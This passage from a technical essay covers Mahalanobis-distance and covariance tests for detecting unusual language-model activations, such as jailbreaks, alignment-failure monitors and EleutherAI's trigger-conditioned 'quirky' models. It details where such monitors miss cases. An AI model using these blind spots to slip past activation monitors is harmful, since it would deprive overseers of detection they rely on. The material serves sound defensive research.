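The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over the eigenvectors of Σ. Each term is the squared projection of x − μ onto an eigenvector, divided by the reference variance along that eigenvector. A deviation of 1 therefore contributes 100 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.01 in a direction with a standard deviation of 10. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) found an image model for which the low-variance directions accounted for most of the detection of unfamiliar images.

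Each direction contributes 1 to d² on average for the reference class, so in D dimensions the average of d² is D. The detector flags any input beyond a cut-off, such as the distance that 5% of trusted inputs exceed. According to *How is BERT surprised?* (2021), the negative log-likelihood under a Gaussian fitted to the reference set is d²/2 plus a constant, so the flagged inputs are the least likely under this Gaussian.

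The cut-off should come from trusted examples that were not used in the fit. Suppose the reference class is Gaussian and the reference set has twice as many examples as dimensions. The examples used in the fit have an average squared distance of about D, the number of dimensions, but new examples from the same class average about 2D, because the sample covariance matrix underestimates some variances.

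### The average distance of a new class

Let a new class have mean ν and covariance matrix C. Write x − μ as (x − ν) + (ν − μ) and expand the square. The cross terms average to zero because x − ν does. For any vector z, zᵀΣ⁻¹z equals the trace of Σ⁻¹zzᵀ, and the average of (x − ν)(x − ν)ᵀ is C. The average squared distance is therefore

E[d²] = tr(Σ⁻¹C) + (ν − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(ν − μ)

The first term depends on the new class's spread and the second on its shift in mean. The decomposition does not assume Gaussian activations. If a property is encoded only in the covariance, the second term is zero, so the property can affect the average distance only through the trace.

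The following table applies the formula to Gaussian classes in two dimensions. The reference class has mean zero and identity covariance, and the cut-off of d² = 5.99 flags 5% of its points.

| New class | Average of d² | Variance of d² | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 2 | 4 | 5% |
| Mean shifted by 2 | 6 | 20 | 42% |
| Standard deviation 3 in both directions | 18 | 324 | 72% |
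| Standard deviation 0.5 in both directions | 0.5 | 0.25 | Less than 0.001% |
| Correlation of 0.8, same variances | 2 | 6.56 | 7% |

The detector works well for the shifted and wider classes, but it misses the narrower class almost completely and barely responds to the correlated one.

### Classes narrower than the reference

Whether the detector can find a difference in spread depends on which class supplies the reference set. In the one-dimensional example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, a detector fitted to the narrow class flags 51% of the wide class at a 5% false-positive rate. At the same false-positive rate, a detector fitted to the wide class flags about four in a billion of the narrow class. The second detector's AUROC is 0.20, meaning it usually scores examples from the narrow class as less anomalous than examples from the wide class.

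In many dimensions, a small difference in spread is enough to separate the two classes by distance. If the reference has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 independent directions and the new class has 0.8, the average squared distance falls from 100 to 64 and the AUROC is about 0.01.

A second cut-off at the low end fixes this. If the detector flags the nearest 2.5% of the reference class as well as the farthest 2.5%, it catches 87% of the narrower class in the 100-dimensional example. In the one-dimensional example, the low cut-off catches only 7%, because many points of the wide class also lie near the centre.

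*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) observed this reversal in language models. Saghir used nine numbers to summarise how each text's activations change across the layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, then fitted a mean and covariance matrix to these numbers for 200 to 250 ordinary texts. On held-out tweets of similar length, the Mahalanobis distance detected hate speech with an AUROC of 0.444, below the chance level of 0.5. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the same nine numbers reached 0.644.

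The hateful tweets had a mean slightly farther from the reference than other tweets did, which added 0.38 to their average squared distance, but their smaller spread subtracted 2.08. Toxic chat messages and ironic tweets showed the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.457 and 0.435. These properties are partly encoded in the mean, since a linear classifier can detect them, but the difference in spread affects the distance more than the difference in means does.

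To test this explanation, Saghir moved each unusual text's features towards or away from the centre of that text's class until the spread of the two classes contributed equally to the distance. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hate speech and from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic chat. For spam, which is more spread out than ordinary messages, it fell from 0.742 to 0.636. The reversal is not a general rule, as none of ten further datasets clearly showed it. Five gave results above chance and five were inconclusive.

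Repairs also make detection worse when the unusual class is wider. Saghir tried a typicality control, which replaces the distance with a density calibrated on held-out reference texts. With a slightly different set of features, it raised the AUROC for hate speech from 0.406 to 0.494 but lowered it for spam from 0.831 to 0.691.

### Changes in correlation

In the table's last row, the new class has variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so tr(Σ⁻¹C) is 1 + 1 = 2, the same as for the reference. Its variances along the two diagonals are 1.8 and 0.2. The increase in mean squared distance along one diagonal exactly offsets the decrease along the other, and the AUROC is 0.45.

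The variance of d² does change. For a Gaussian class centred on the reference mean, it is 2 tr((Σ⁻¹C)²), or 2(1.8² + 0.2²) = 6.56, compared with 4 for the reference. One input gives little evidence of this difference, but a batch can give enough. With 500 reference inputs, the standard error of the sample variance is about 0.5, so an increase of 2.56 is easy to detect.

For Gaussian classes with a shared mean, the average and the variance of d² together are enough to detect any difference in covariance. Rescale the axes so that the reference covariance is the identity, and let λ₁, …, λ_D be the new class's variances along its own eigenvectors. The average of d² is the sum of the λᵢ, and its variance is twice the sum of their squares. It follows that

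(λ₁ − 1)² + … + (λ_D − 1)² = ½Var(d²) − 2E[d²] + D

The right-hand side is zero only if every λᵢ is 1, which means the covariance matrices are equal. If the new class is not Gaussian, its fourth moments also affect the variance of d², so a test on the whole distribution of distances is safer. Tests can also compare the activations themselves. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* compares a batch of a model's hidden states with an attack-free reference set, and its test detected jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) better than standard two-sample tests. In practice, according to the paper, ordinary traffic heavily dilutes attacks, which makes them harder for any batch test to detect.

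The average squared distance stays fixed in this example because the reference has no correlation. If the reference has a correlation of −0.8 and the new class has +0.8, the average rises from 2 to 9.1. If the reference has a correlation of 0.8 and the new class has 0.9, the average falls from 2 to 1.6, so the new class appears more typical than the reference data itself.

Mixing both classes into the reference set can hide a difference in correlation. If two equally common classes have correlations of −0.8 and +0.8, their pooled covariance matrix has no correlation, and both classes have the same distribution of distances, so no test on the distances can tell them apart.

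Simplifying the distance makes it miss more differences. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the change in activation from each layer to the next and divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation. This ignores correlations between coordinates, so within a layer the score cannot separate a class with a correlation of −0.8 from one with +0.8, even when the reference contains only one of them. Other detectors average all of a text's token activations before measuring the distance. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives an example in which ordinary and unusual texts have the same averages, so the distance cannot distinguish them even though their individual tokens differ.

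### One shared covariance matrix or one per class

When the reference data contain several known classes, a detector can fit a mean for each class and either one shared covariance matrix or a separate matrix for each class. If the matrix is shared, comparing an activation's distances to two class means amounts to LDA, which cannot detect a property encoded in the covariance rather than the mean. The comparison becomes QDA if each class has its own matrix and the log-determinants and class frequencies are included.

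The distance can still respond to overall spread under a shared covariance matrix. In the one-dimensional example, the shared variance is 5, so d² is x²/5, which ranks the wide class above the narrow one with an AUROC of 0.80. But the distance only measures how unusual a point is, and it misses a difference purely in correlation when the correlations cancel in the shared matrix.

In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed fitting one mean per class and a shared covariance matrix to an image classifier's activations, and using the distance to the nearest class mean to detect images unlike the training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies the same design to a safety classifier for language models, with one mean for safe inputs and one for unsafe inputs. *TrajGuard* (2026), which detects jailbreaks during text generation, instead projects benign and malicious activations onto principal components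 and fits a separate mean and covariance matrix to each class. Its two distances can therefore reflect a difference in covariance, if the projection keeps the relevant directions.

A popular variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the reference data. If all the class means are equal, the shared within-class covariance matrix equals the overall one, and the relative distance is zero everywhere. It therefore cannot detect differences among the reference classes that lie only in their covariance.

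*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested whether the shared-covariance assumption holds for image classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In many classifiers, the length of the activation vector varies far more within and between classes than a shared Gaussian fit predicts. Short vectors get small distances whether or not the image resembles the training images. For instance, images of a single colour often produce short vectors and are not flagged as unusual.

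The proposed remedy is to scale every activation to length 1 before fitting the means and the covariance matrix. In one model, SwinV2-B, this reduced the average squared relative difference between a class's variance and the shared variance from 0.26 to 0.12. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepted fell from 58.2% to 31.3% on one test set. Across 44 models and five test sets, this share fell on average from 42.5% to 34.9%, though three models did worse. Two of the three came from a training method whose models already had well-behaved lengths.

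Normalising helps here because length varies for reasons unrelated to whether an image is familiar. But for an auditor looking for a covariance-coded property, length may be the signal, and normalising would remove a difference in overall spread. Janiak and colleagues allow partial normalisation by dividing each activation by its length raised to a power β, where 0 leaves the activation unchanged and 1 normalises it fully. The best β varies between models and datasets, and they choose it using only the geometry of the reference data.

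### EleutherAI's tests on quirky models

EleutherAI tested whether Mahalanobis distance can detect that a language model has switched to a different way of answering. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the researchers trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it contained Bob. They fitted a Gaussian to the outputs of linear probes on Alice's easy questions, then used the distance from it to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's. EleutherAI later reported an average AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could have achieved this by recognizing which name was in the prompt.

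*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used a harder test. Each character had 16 names, and no name appeared in both the reference set and the test set. The reference set contained only Alice-like prompts from the easiest quarter of questions, while the test set contained both kinds of prompt from the hardest quarter. This time the detector used the activations directly. Its mean AUROC was 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B.

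Results varied widely between tasks. Many detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic for both models, but most did little better than chance on Llama's other tasks. In some cases Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was nothing to detect. But it had learned to do so for questions about city populations and sentiment, where the average AUROCs over all the detectors were only 0.494 and 0.528, respectively.

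The distance between the class means explains most of this variation. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the Alice and Bob means by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In a blog post on the same line of experiments, EleutherAI mentions three exceptions, individual layers of Mistral that had fairly high AUROCs despite a low ratio. A difference in covariance could explain these exceptions, but so could a small shift in mean along a low-variance direction, because the Mahalanobis distance magnifies such a shift and the ratio does not.

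More flexible methods gave little sign of a hidden covariance difference. One detector fitted a second Gaussian, with its own covariance matrix, to the unlabelled test data and compared the two likelihoods. On Mistral it reached 0.828, about the same as the plain distance. Quantum entropy, which rescales the test data by the reference covariance and gives extra weight to the direction with the most excess variance, did better, at 0.936. This result is weak evidence for covariance coding, because a test set that mixes two classes with different means also has excess variance along the difference in means.

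EleutherAI estimated how much each attention head in the first layer affected Mistral's answers to the population questions. Along the main direction of variation, these effects varied far more for Bob's prompts than for Alice's, but the two groups did not separate. This resembles a difference encoded in covariance, although it appears in estimated effects rather than in activations.

After the poor results on Llama, EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority. It concluded that a model can develop important unusual behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect.

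### A second check on a safety classifier

The distance may be more useful as a supplement to a trained classifier. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise unsafe conversations and tested it on seven kinds of misbehaviour missing from its training data. They then fitted a Gaussian to the classifier's final hidden activations on safe conversations and added a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance to the classifier's score.

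With the cut-off set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, the classifier based on Gemma 2 9B detected 38.8% of the misbehaviour on its own and 44.8% when combined with the Mahalanobis distance. Detection rose most for jailbreaks, from 46.3% to 64.7%, but only from 0% to 1.8% for insecure code. Because the combined score adds the distance, any misbehaviour whose activations are less spread out than those of safe conversations would become harder to detect.

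The distance also responds to harmless differences. The combined detector flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili, while the classifier alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set cut this to 7.6% without making the detector worse at catching misbehaviour. The original set probably had almost no variance in the directions that distinguish Swahili, so those directions had very large weights until the added conversations supplied some variance.

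## Comparing two covariance matrices directly

Quadratic probes and the Mahalanobis distance score one activation at a time. With labelled examples of both classes, an auditor can also test whether the classes have different covariance matrices without using a classifier. The sample covariance matrices will differ even if the true ones are the same, so the auditor needs a measure of the difference and an estimate of how large it would be by chance.

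### The Frobenius difference

The Frobenius norm of a matrix, ‖Σ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The normalised Frobenius difference divides the norm of the difference between two covariance matrices by the average of their norms:

F = ‖Σ_A − Σ_B‖ / ½(‖Σ_A‖ + ‖Σ_B‖)

F is 0 when the matrices are equal. If they have equal norms, F is at most √2 (about 1.41), reached when the two classes vary in entirely separate directions. For the earlier pair of correlated classes, with variances of 5 and covariances of −4 and +4, F is 1.25. Rotating the axes does not change F, so it is the same whether the difference appears as spread or as correlation.

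Directions with large variance dominate F. Suppose both classes have a standard deviation of 1 in 49 directions, but in a fiftieth direction the first class has 0.1 and the second has 0.3. The fiftieth direction is highly informative, but F is only 0.011.

### Variance ratios

Another measure is the ratio of the two classes' variances along a direction w:

λ = wᵀΣ_B w / wᵀΣ_A w

The directions with the most extreme ratios are solutions of Σ_B w = λΣ_A w. The solutions w are called generalised eigenvectors, and their ratios λ are called generalised eigenvalues. There are D ratios in D dimensions, and they all equal 1 if the covariance matrices are equal. The correlated classes have ratios of 9 and 1/9, along the two diagonals. In the 50-dimensional example, one ratio is 9 and the other 49 are 1, so it is obvious that the matrices differ in a single direction, which F barely detects.

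For Gaussian classes with a shared mean and equal frequencies, the ratios contain everything that quadratic discriminant analysis uses. If zᵢ is an activation's position along the i-th direction, in units of class A's standard deviation, its QDA score is

s = ½ Σᵢ [(1 − 1/λᵢ)zᵢ² − ln λᵢ]

Neuroscientists have long used variance ratios. *A tutorial on generalized eigendecomposition for denoising, contrast enhancement, and dimension reduction* (Cohen, 2021) describes applications from separating brain rhythms to detecting epileptic spikes. In brain-computer interfaces, the method is called common spatial patterns. It finds weighted sums of electrode signals whose variance is as large as possible in one class and as small as possible in the other (*Spatial Filtering for Brain Computer Interfaces*, 2018). *Transferring Spatial Filters via Tangent Space Alignment in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2025)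 uses a typical pipeline, which keeps the three directions with the highest variance ratios and the three with the lowest, then classifies imagined movements by the logarithm of the variance along them.

The method does not transfer exactly to language models. One trial of a brain recording contains many time points, so a detector can compute the trial's variance. A text that yields a single activation has no variance to compute, so the detector has to use the squared projection instead. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) still applies the same mathematics to language model activations and uses the eigenvalues to judge how well a dataset isolates a single feature.

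Like QDA, variance ratios need shrinkage when class A has fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) compares a model's activations on its own generated text with those on a new task, and adds 0.01 to every variance in the denominator.

### The KL divergence and its two parts

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from one distribution to another is the average log-odds in favour of the first, taken over points drawn from it. For two Gaussians, the average of the divergences in both directions is

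¼ Σᵢ (λᵢ + 1/λᵢ − 2) + ¼ δᵀ(Σ_A⁻¹ + Σ_B⁻¹)δ

The sum over the variance ratios is the covariance part of the divergence, and the term in δ, the difference in means, is the mean part. A variance ratio of 9 in one direction contributes 1.78 to the covariance part. Two classes with equal covariances would need means 1.9 standard deviations apart to have a divergence of 1.78.

If a property is covariance-coded, the mean part is zero and the covariance part makes up the whole divergence. The converse does not hold in samples, because chance differences contribute to both parts.

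### How much two samples differ by chance

The earlier range of 0.09 to 2.9 for sample variances whose true value is 1 applies to 100 examples in 50 dimensions. In general, the limits are (1 ± √(D/n))² for n examples in D dimensions. Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* shows a more extreme case, a typical sample of 10 observations in 10 dimensions whose eigenvalues run from 0.003 to 3.07 although every true value is 1. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that such a profile could easily lead someone to see low-dimensional structure that does not exist.

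Ratios between two samples vary more, because the numerator and the denominator are both noisy. Wang and Yao (2015), in *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application*, give the limits for large samples. With y = D/n in both classes, the ratios between two classes with identical covariance matrices fill the range

((1 ± √(2y − y²)) / (1 − y))²

They also show how large a true ratio in a single direction has to be before it produces a sample ratio outside this range. In 50 dimensions, the formulas give the following figures:

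| Examples per class | Sample ratios when the covariances are equal | Smallest true ratio that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 to 14 | 3.7 |
| 250 | 0.25 to 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 0.39 to 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.75 to 1.3 | 1.15 |

With 100 examples per class, an auditor should therefore expect to find a direction in which one class seems to have 14 times the variance of the other, even if the classes are identical. A true ratio of 3 can't be distinguished from this sampling error, while a true ratio of 9 appears as about 22. Only the ratio of dimensions to examples matters, so the 500-example row corresponds to about 41,000 examples per class at width 4,096. Measuring the variance ratio again in the chosen direction on fresh examples removes the exaggeration, so for identical classes it falls from 14 to about 1.

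F has a chance level too. With 100 examples per class in 50 dimensions, two classes with identity covariance have an F of about 0.82. The chance level is lower when a few directions hold most of the variance, because fewer entries then contribute noise. No fixed value of F therefore counts as large, so the auditor has to find the chance level for each dataset.

### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates the chance level by shuffling the labels. Cabassi, Pigoli and colleagues (2017), in *Permutation tests for the equality of covariance operators of functional data*, set out the procedure for curves, such as records of how much mice run on a wheel over time. For two classes of activations, it goes as follows:

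1. Subtract from each activation the mean of its own class.
2. Compute the two covariance matrices and a measure of their difference, such as F.
3. Shuffle the class labels, keep the class sizes the same, and compute the measure again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, say w, and count the number of shuffles, b, that give a difference at least as large as the real labels did.
5. Report (b + 1)/(w + 1) as the p-value.

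If the classes have the same distribution, the real labels are equivalent to a random assignment and should not give an unusually large difference. As *A robust covariance testing approach for high-throughput data* (2016) points out, the permutation test needs no correction for sampling bias, because the same bias affects the differences computed with real and shuffled labels.

The added 1s count the real labelling as one of the possible assignments, so with 1,000 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this formula is exact when the shuffles are distinct. Many software packages report b/w instead, which can be zero. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), b/w usually understates the p-value by about 1/w.

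Cohen records the largest variance ratio in each shuffle and compares the largest ratio in the real data with these values. This accounts for the analysis searching every direction for an extreme value. The same procedure works with other measures. Cabassi and colleagues cite earlier work in which tests had more power when they compared the square roots of the covariance matrices, which give less weight to the directions with the largest variance.

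### Shuffling tests for identical distributions

The centring in step 1 is essential. Suppose two classes both have identity covariance in 50 dimensions, but their means are 10 standard deviations apart. With 100 examples per class and the real labels, F is about 0.82, all of it due to noise. Each shuffled group contains examples from both classes, so without centring its variance along δ is about 26 instead of 1. This shared variance inflates the denominator of F much more than the numerator, and F falls to about 0.36. The real value is then far above the shuffled ones, so the difference between the covariance matrices appears highly significant even though they are equal.

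Centring on the wrong point causes a related error. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measure each class's scatter around a centre shared by all classes. They show that this scatter equals the class's covariance matrix plus a term for the distance between its mean and the centre. They want both terms for steering, but in a test of covariances the second is an error. If an auditor measured both classes around the mean of class A, a class B with variance 1 and a mean 2 units away would appear to have a variance of 5.

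Even after centring, a shuffle test checks whether two distributions are identical, and classes with equal covariances can differ in other ways. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) notes that such tests are generally not valid for the equality of a single parameter, even in very large samples. Suppose there are 900 examples of the earlier class that is always at ±1 and 100 of the standard normal class, which has the same variance. The sample variance of the normal class is noisy, but shuffling mixes its examples with the 900 whose squares are all 1, so the shuffled differences in variance are less noisy than the real one. A test at the 5% level would then wrongly reject equal variances about half the time.

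Equal class sizes largely prevent this error in the example. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) describes a more general remedy, which is to divide the measure by an estimate of its standard error before shuffling.

### Tests designed for many dimensions

Statisticians have also developed tests that need no shuffling. The classical likelihood-ratio test compares determinants, and it becomes unreliable long before the dimensions outnumber the examples. In one simulation in *Two sample tests for high-dimensional covariance matrices* (Li and Chen, 2012), with 60 examples per class in 40 dimensions, it rejected equality every time even though the covariances were equal. According to *Covariance matrix testing in high dimension using random projections* (2020), such tests fail altogether when there are more dimensions than examples, and statisticians usually use the Frobenius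 distance instead.

The squared Frobenius distance between two sample covariance matrices overestimates the true squared distance on average. For identity covariances with 100 examples per class and 50 dimensions, it averages 51.5 instead of 0. Li and Chen remove this bias by using only pairs of different examples. After centring, the average of (xᵢ·xⱼ)² over pairs from one class estimates the squared norm of that class's covariance matrix, and the same average over pairs from different classes estimates the cross term. Their test needs only these inner products, so it doesn't require computing a D × D matrix.

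In their main simulation, with normal data and between 32 and 700 dimensions, the false-positive rate stayed between 3% and 6% for a nominal 5%. The power, meaning the share of simulations in which the test found a real difference, depended on the number of examples and hardly at all on the number of dimensions:

| Examples per class | Power |
|---|---|
| 20 | 26–29% |
| 50 | 75–85% |
| 80 | 96–100% |
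| 100 | 99–100% |

The two covariance matrices in this simulation have a true F of about 0.47. Li and Chen's formula for the noise implies more generally that detecting a difference with 80% power at the 5% level takes roughly 10/F² examples per class. This gives 45 examples for F = 0.47, which agrees with the table, and 1,000 for F = 0.1.

Under this rule, a difference that involves many directions takes fewer examples to detect than one confined to a few. Suppose the width is 4,096 and the classes differ in a single direction, with a variance of 1 in every other direction. If the standard deviation in that direction is 1 in one class and 3 in the other, F is 0.12 and the test needs about 650 examples per class. If the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.3, it needs more than six million. *A New Two-Sample Test for Covariance Matrices in High Dimensions* (2025) reduces this weakness by combining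 a whole-matrix test with a comparison of the largest eigenvalues, but would still miss a difference in a low-variance direction.

Li and Chen's test also assumes that the variance is spread over many directions. On skewed data, its false-positive rate reached up to 15.5% in 32 dimensions but was near 5% in 700. Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2022), in *Two-Sample Test for High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, use a more flexible approximation to the chance distribution and report that it controls false positives much better.

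### Hate speech and academic topics

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, directly compared the covariances of pairs of classes in language models. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and BERT-large, a much older and smaller model from Google. The three pairs were computer science and Shakespeare, information security and the theory of computation, and hateful and non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US election.

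For each class they took 100 sentences, averaged the final layer's activations over each sentence's tokens, and reduced the result to 50 principal components. They then computed F and shuffled the labels 1,000 times. The distance ratio in the table is the average cosine distance between sentences of different classes divided by the average within classes, so a value of 1 means no separation.

| Pair | Model | Distance ratio | F | p-value | Covariance share of KL |
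|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, Shakespeare | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.406 | 1.238 | < 0.001 | 43% |
| | BERT | 1.487 | 1.267 | < 0.001 | 40% |
| Information security, theory of computation | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.358 | 1.268 | < 0.001 | 44% |
| | BERT | 1.505 | 1.195 | < 0.001 | 47% |
| Hateful, non-hateful | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.012 | 0.416 | 0.025 | 93–94% |
| | BERT | 1.012 | 0.492 | 0.130 | 93–94% |

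The covariances of the academic classes almost certainly differ, and the size of F is more convincing evidence of this than the p-values. Gaussian classes with equal covariances would have an F of at most about 0.9 at this sample size, but the observed values are 1.2 to 1.3, close to the maximum of 1.41. The p-values are weaker evidence because Ponde and colleagues describe shuffling the labels without first centring each class. The classes have clearly different means, so the test could have rejected equality for that reason alone. The different means also show that the topics are not encoded in covariance alone.

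For hate speech, the class means are close together, so the lack of centring matters little. The evidence for a difference in covariance is marginal in one model (p = 0.025, or 0.05 after correcting for testing two models) and absent in the other.

Ponde and colleagues also prefixed each sentence with an instruction to classify the text. F for hate speech fell to 0.389 in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.058) and 0.483 in BERT (p = 0.165). For computer science and Shakespeare in GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 1.238 to 1.157 and remained significant. They explain that an identical prompt pulls all the activations towards one region and compresses the differences between them. But uniform compression would leave F unchanged, because it shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

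They conclude that neither the means nor the covariances carry a reliable signal about hate speech. That is fair, but the test was not very sensitive. By the rule above, a test with 100 examples per class would often miss a true F below about 0.3. The study also used only the final layer. By that point, a network should already have converted any property encoded in the covariance that it uses for its output into a difference in means.

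### The covariance share for identical classes

The covariance part makes up 93 to 94% of the KL divergence between hateful and non-hateful tweets. Ponde and colleagues do not report what this share would be if the two classes were identical. Without that baseline, we can't judge whether the share confirms that the means contribute essentially nothing, as they claim, or whether it supports the further conclusion that the models encode hate speech in the covariance.

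Suppose both classes are samples of 100 from the same Gaussian in 50 dimensions. The divergence does not change under invertible linear maps, so the true covariance can be taken as the identity. The inverse of a sample covariance matrix is then too large on average, by a factor of

99/(99 − 50 − 1) = 99/48 ≈ 2.06

The traces of Σ_A⁻¹Σ_B and Σ_B⁻¹Σ_A therefore both average 50 × 2.06 = 103.1, whereas equal matrices would give 50. The covariance part has an expected value of ½(103.1 − 50) = 26.6. The squared distance between the two sample means averages 50 × 2/100 = 1, so the mean part has an expected value of ½ × 2.06 = 1.03. The covariance part is 26.6/(26.6 + 1.03), or about 96%, of the expected total.

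Reducing the activations to principal components first does not change this result for Gaussian data. Adding more examples does not change it either, because both parts shrink together. The share is close to the fraction of the estimated numbers that belong to the covariance matrix. In 50 dimensions, a covariance matrix has 1,275 distinct entries and a mean has 50, so this fraction is 1,275 out of 1,325, or 96%.

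A share of 93 to 94% is therefore no evidence that the models encode hate speech in the covariance, nor does it confirm that the means are equal. Chance moves the share by about one percentage point, so the observed figure is slightly lower than identical classes would usually produce. Equal covariances with means about 0.9 standard deviations apart would give 93 to 94% on average. This is at most weak evidence of a small difference in means, since real activations are not exactly Gaussian.

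The same noise affects the academic pairs. The covariance share in BERT rises from 40% for the first pair to 47% for the second, and Ponde and colleagues infer that the shape of the distributions accounts for more of the distinction as the means converge. But equal covariances would produce the same shares if the means were about 6.1 standard deviations apart for the first pair and 5.3 for the second. The paper's own distance ratio for BERT also rose from 1.487 to 1.505, so by that measure the classes did not converge.

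### When one set of texts is more varied

A real difference in covariance can be unrelated to the property of interest. The covariance matrix of a class is the average covariance within its topics plus the covariance of the topic means. Suppose three topics have means of −3, 0 and 3 along some direction, with a variance of 1 within each. If class A contains only the middle topic and class B contains all three equally, the classes have the same mean but variances of 1 and 7. A quadratic probe would separate them fairly well and a permutation test would correctly detect a difference, but the choice of texts would have caused that difference.

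Length can have a similar effect when researchers average activations over tokens. If the tokens varied independently, averages over 10 tokens would have four times the variance of averages over 40. Tokens in a real text are correlated, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Ponde and colleagues reduced such problems for hate speech by drawing both classes from one collection of tweets about one event. Their academic classes are less comparable, because lines from Shakespeare probably cover more subjects than computer science definitions. This alone could make the covariances differ.

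Xenos and colleagues measured how much topic imbalance can affect a comparison of means. They built steering vectors for ten concepts from training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The plain vector, which runs from the average of all class means to the mean of the target class, had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. Its steering score fell from 0.565 with balanced topics to 0.306.

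To fix this, they kept only the part of the vector that lies in directions where the target class has more scatter than the other classes have on average. This cut the cosine to 0.071 and brought the score to 0.543. It worked because the other classes also varied by topic. If the target texts had varied more by topic than the others, the topic direction would have had extra scatter, and the method would have kept it.

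Cohen advises researchers to match the two sets of data on as many features as possible. If that is impractical, an auditor can shuffle labels only among texts of the same topic and similar length. Each shuffled class then keeps its original mix of topics and lengths, so a difference caused only by that mix also appears in the shuffled data and no longer counts as significant.

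## How often real networks encode properties this way

How common this kind of encoding is depends on what counts as an example. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- The weak claim is that two classes have different covariance matrices.
- The middling claim is that the covariances help to tell the classes apart even after a detector has used the means. A quadratic probe should then do better than a linear one.
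- The strong claim is that the class means are equal, so a linear probe is at chance while a quadratic probe works. Only this makes a property covariance-coded.

The weak claim holds for almost any property. Evidence for the middling claim is mixed, and most of the effects are small. There seems to be no published case of the strong claim holding in an ordinarily trained language model.

### Different covariances are the normal case

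Two groups of texts will almost never produce activations with exactly the same covariance matrix. At width 4,096, each matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and nothing in ordinary training makes them match across groups. Ponde and colleagues found covariance differences between academic topics. Covariances can differ simply because the groups have different means or because one group's texts are more varied.

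Showing that covariances differ therefore says little about whether linear probes miss anything.

### Linear and quadratic probes on real concepts

Oldfield and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in WildGuardMix, a safety dataset with many prompts written to get around safeguards. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. The quadratic probe here is their bilinear baseline, and the polynomial probe includes powers up to the fifth.

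| Model | Linear | Quadratic | Small neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The quadratic probe scores half a point higher on average but lower on one model. With 1,725 test prompts, an accuracy of 87% would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the standard error of F1 is probably similar. The gaps between probes are small, though more reliable than that figure suggests because the probes share test prompts.

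On validation prompts, which come from the same collection as the training data, the quadratic probe scores highest on all four models, by 0.1 to 1.6 points. Some of this advantage disappears on the new prompts in the test set. On Qwen3-30B, the quadratic probe goes from 1.3 points ahead to 0.7 points behind. All four kinds of probe score 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than in validation, so changing the prompts affects scores far more than changing the probe.

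Oldfield and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 10% for some categories of harmful prompt. The 10% figure is the best result among several categories and models, so it probably overstates the usual gain. In another experiment, they evaluated the higher powers only when the lower ones gave an uncertain result. On Gemma, this often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. The linear score is apparently enough for most prompts, and products of coordinates matter mainly in borderline cases.

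As printed, the quadratic probe's score is xᵀAᵀAx, which has no linear term and so is the same for x and −x. If the activations are centred and the classes are of equal size, the class means are opposite, and the two classes can have different average scores only if their covariances differ. The probe's F1 of 88.79 would then mean that covariances alone separate harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as means do.

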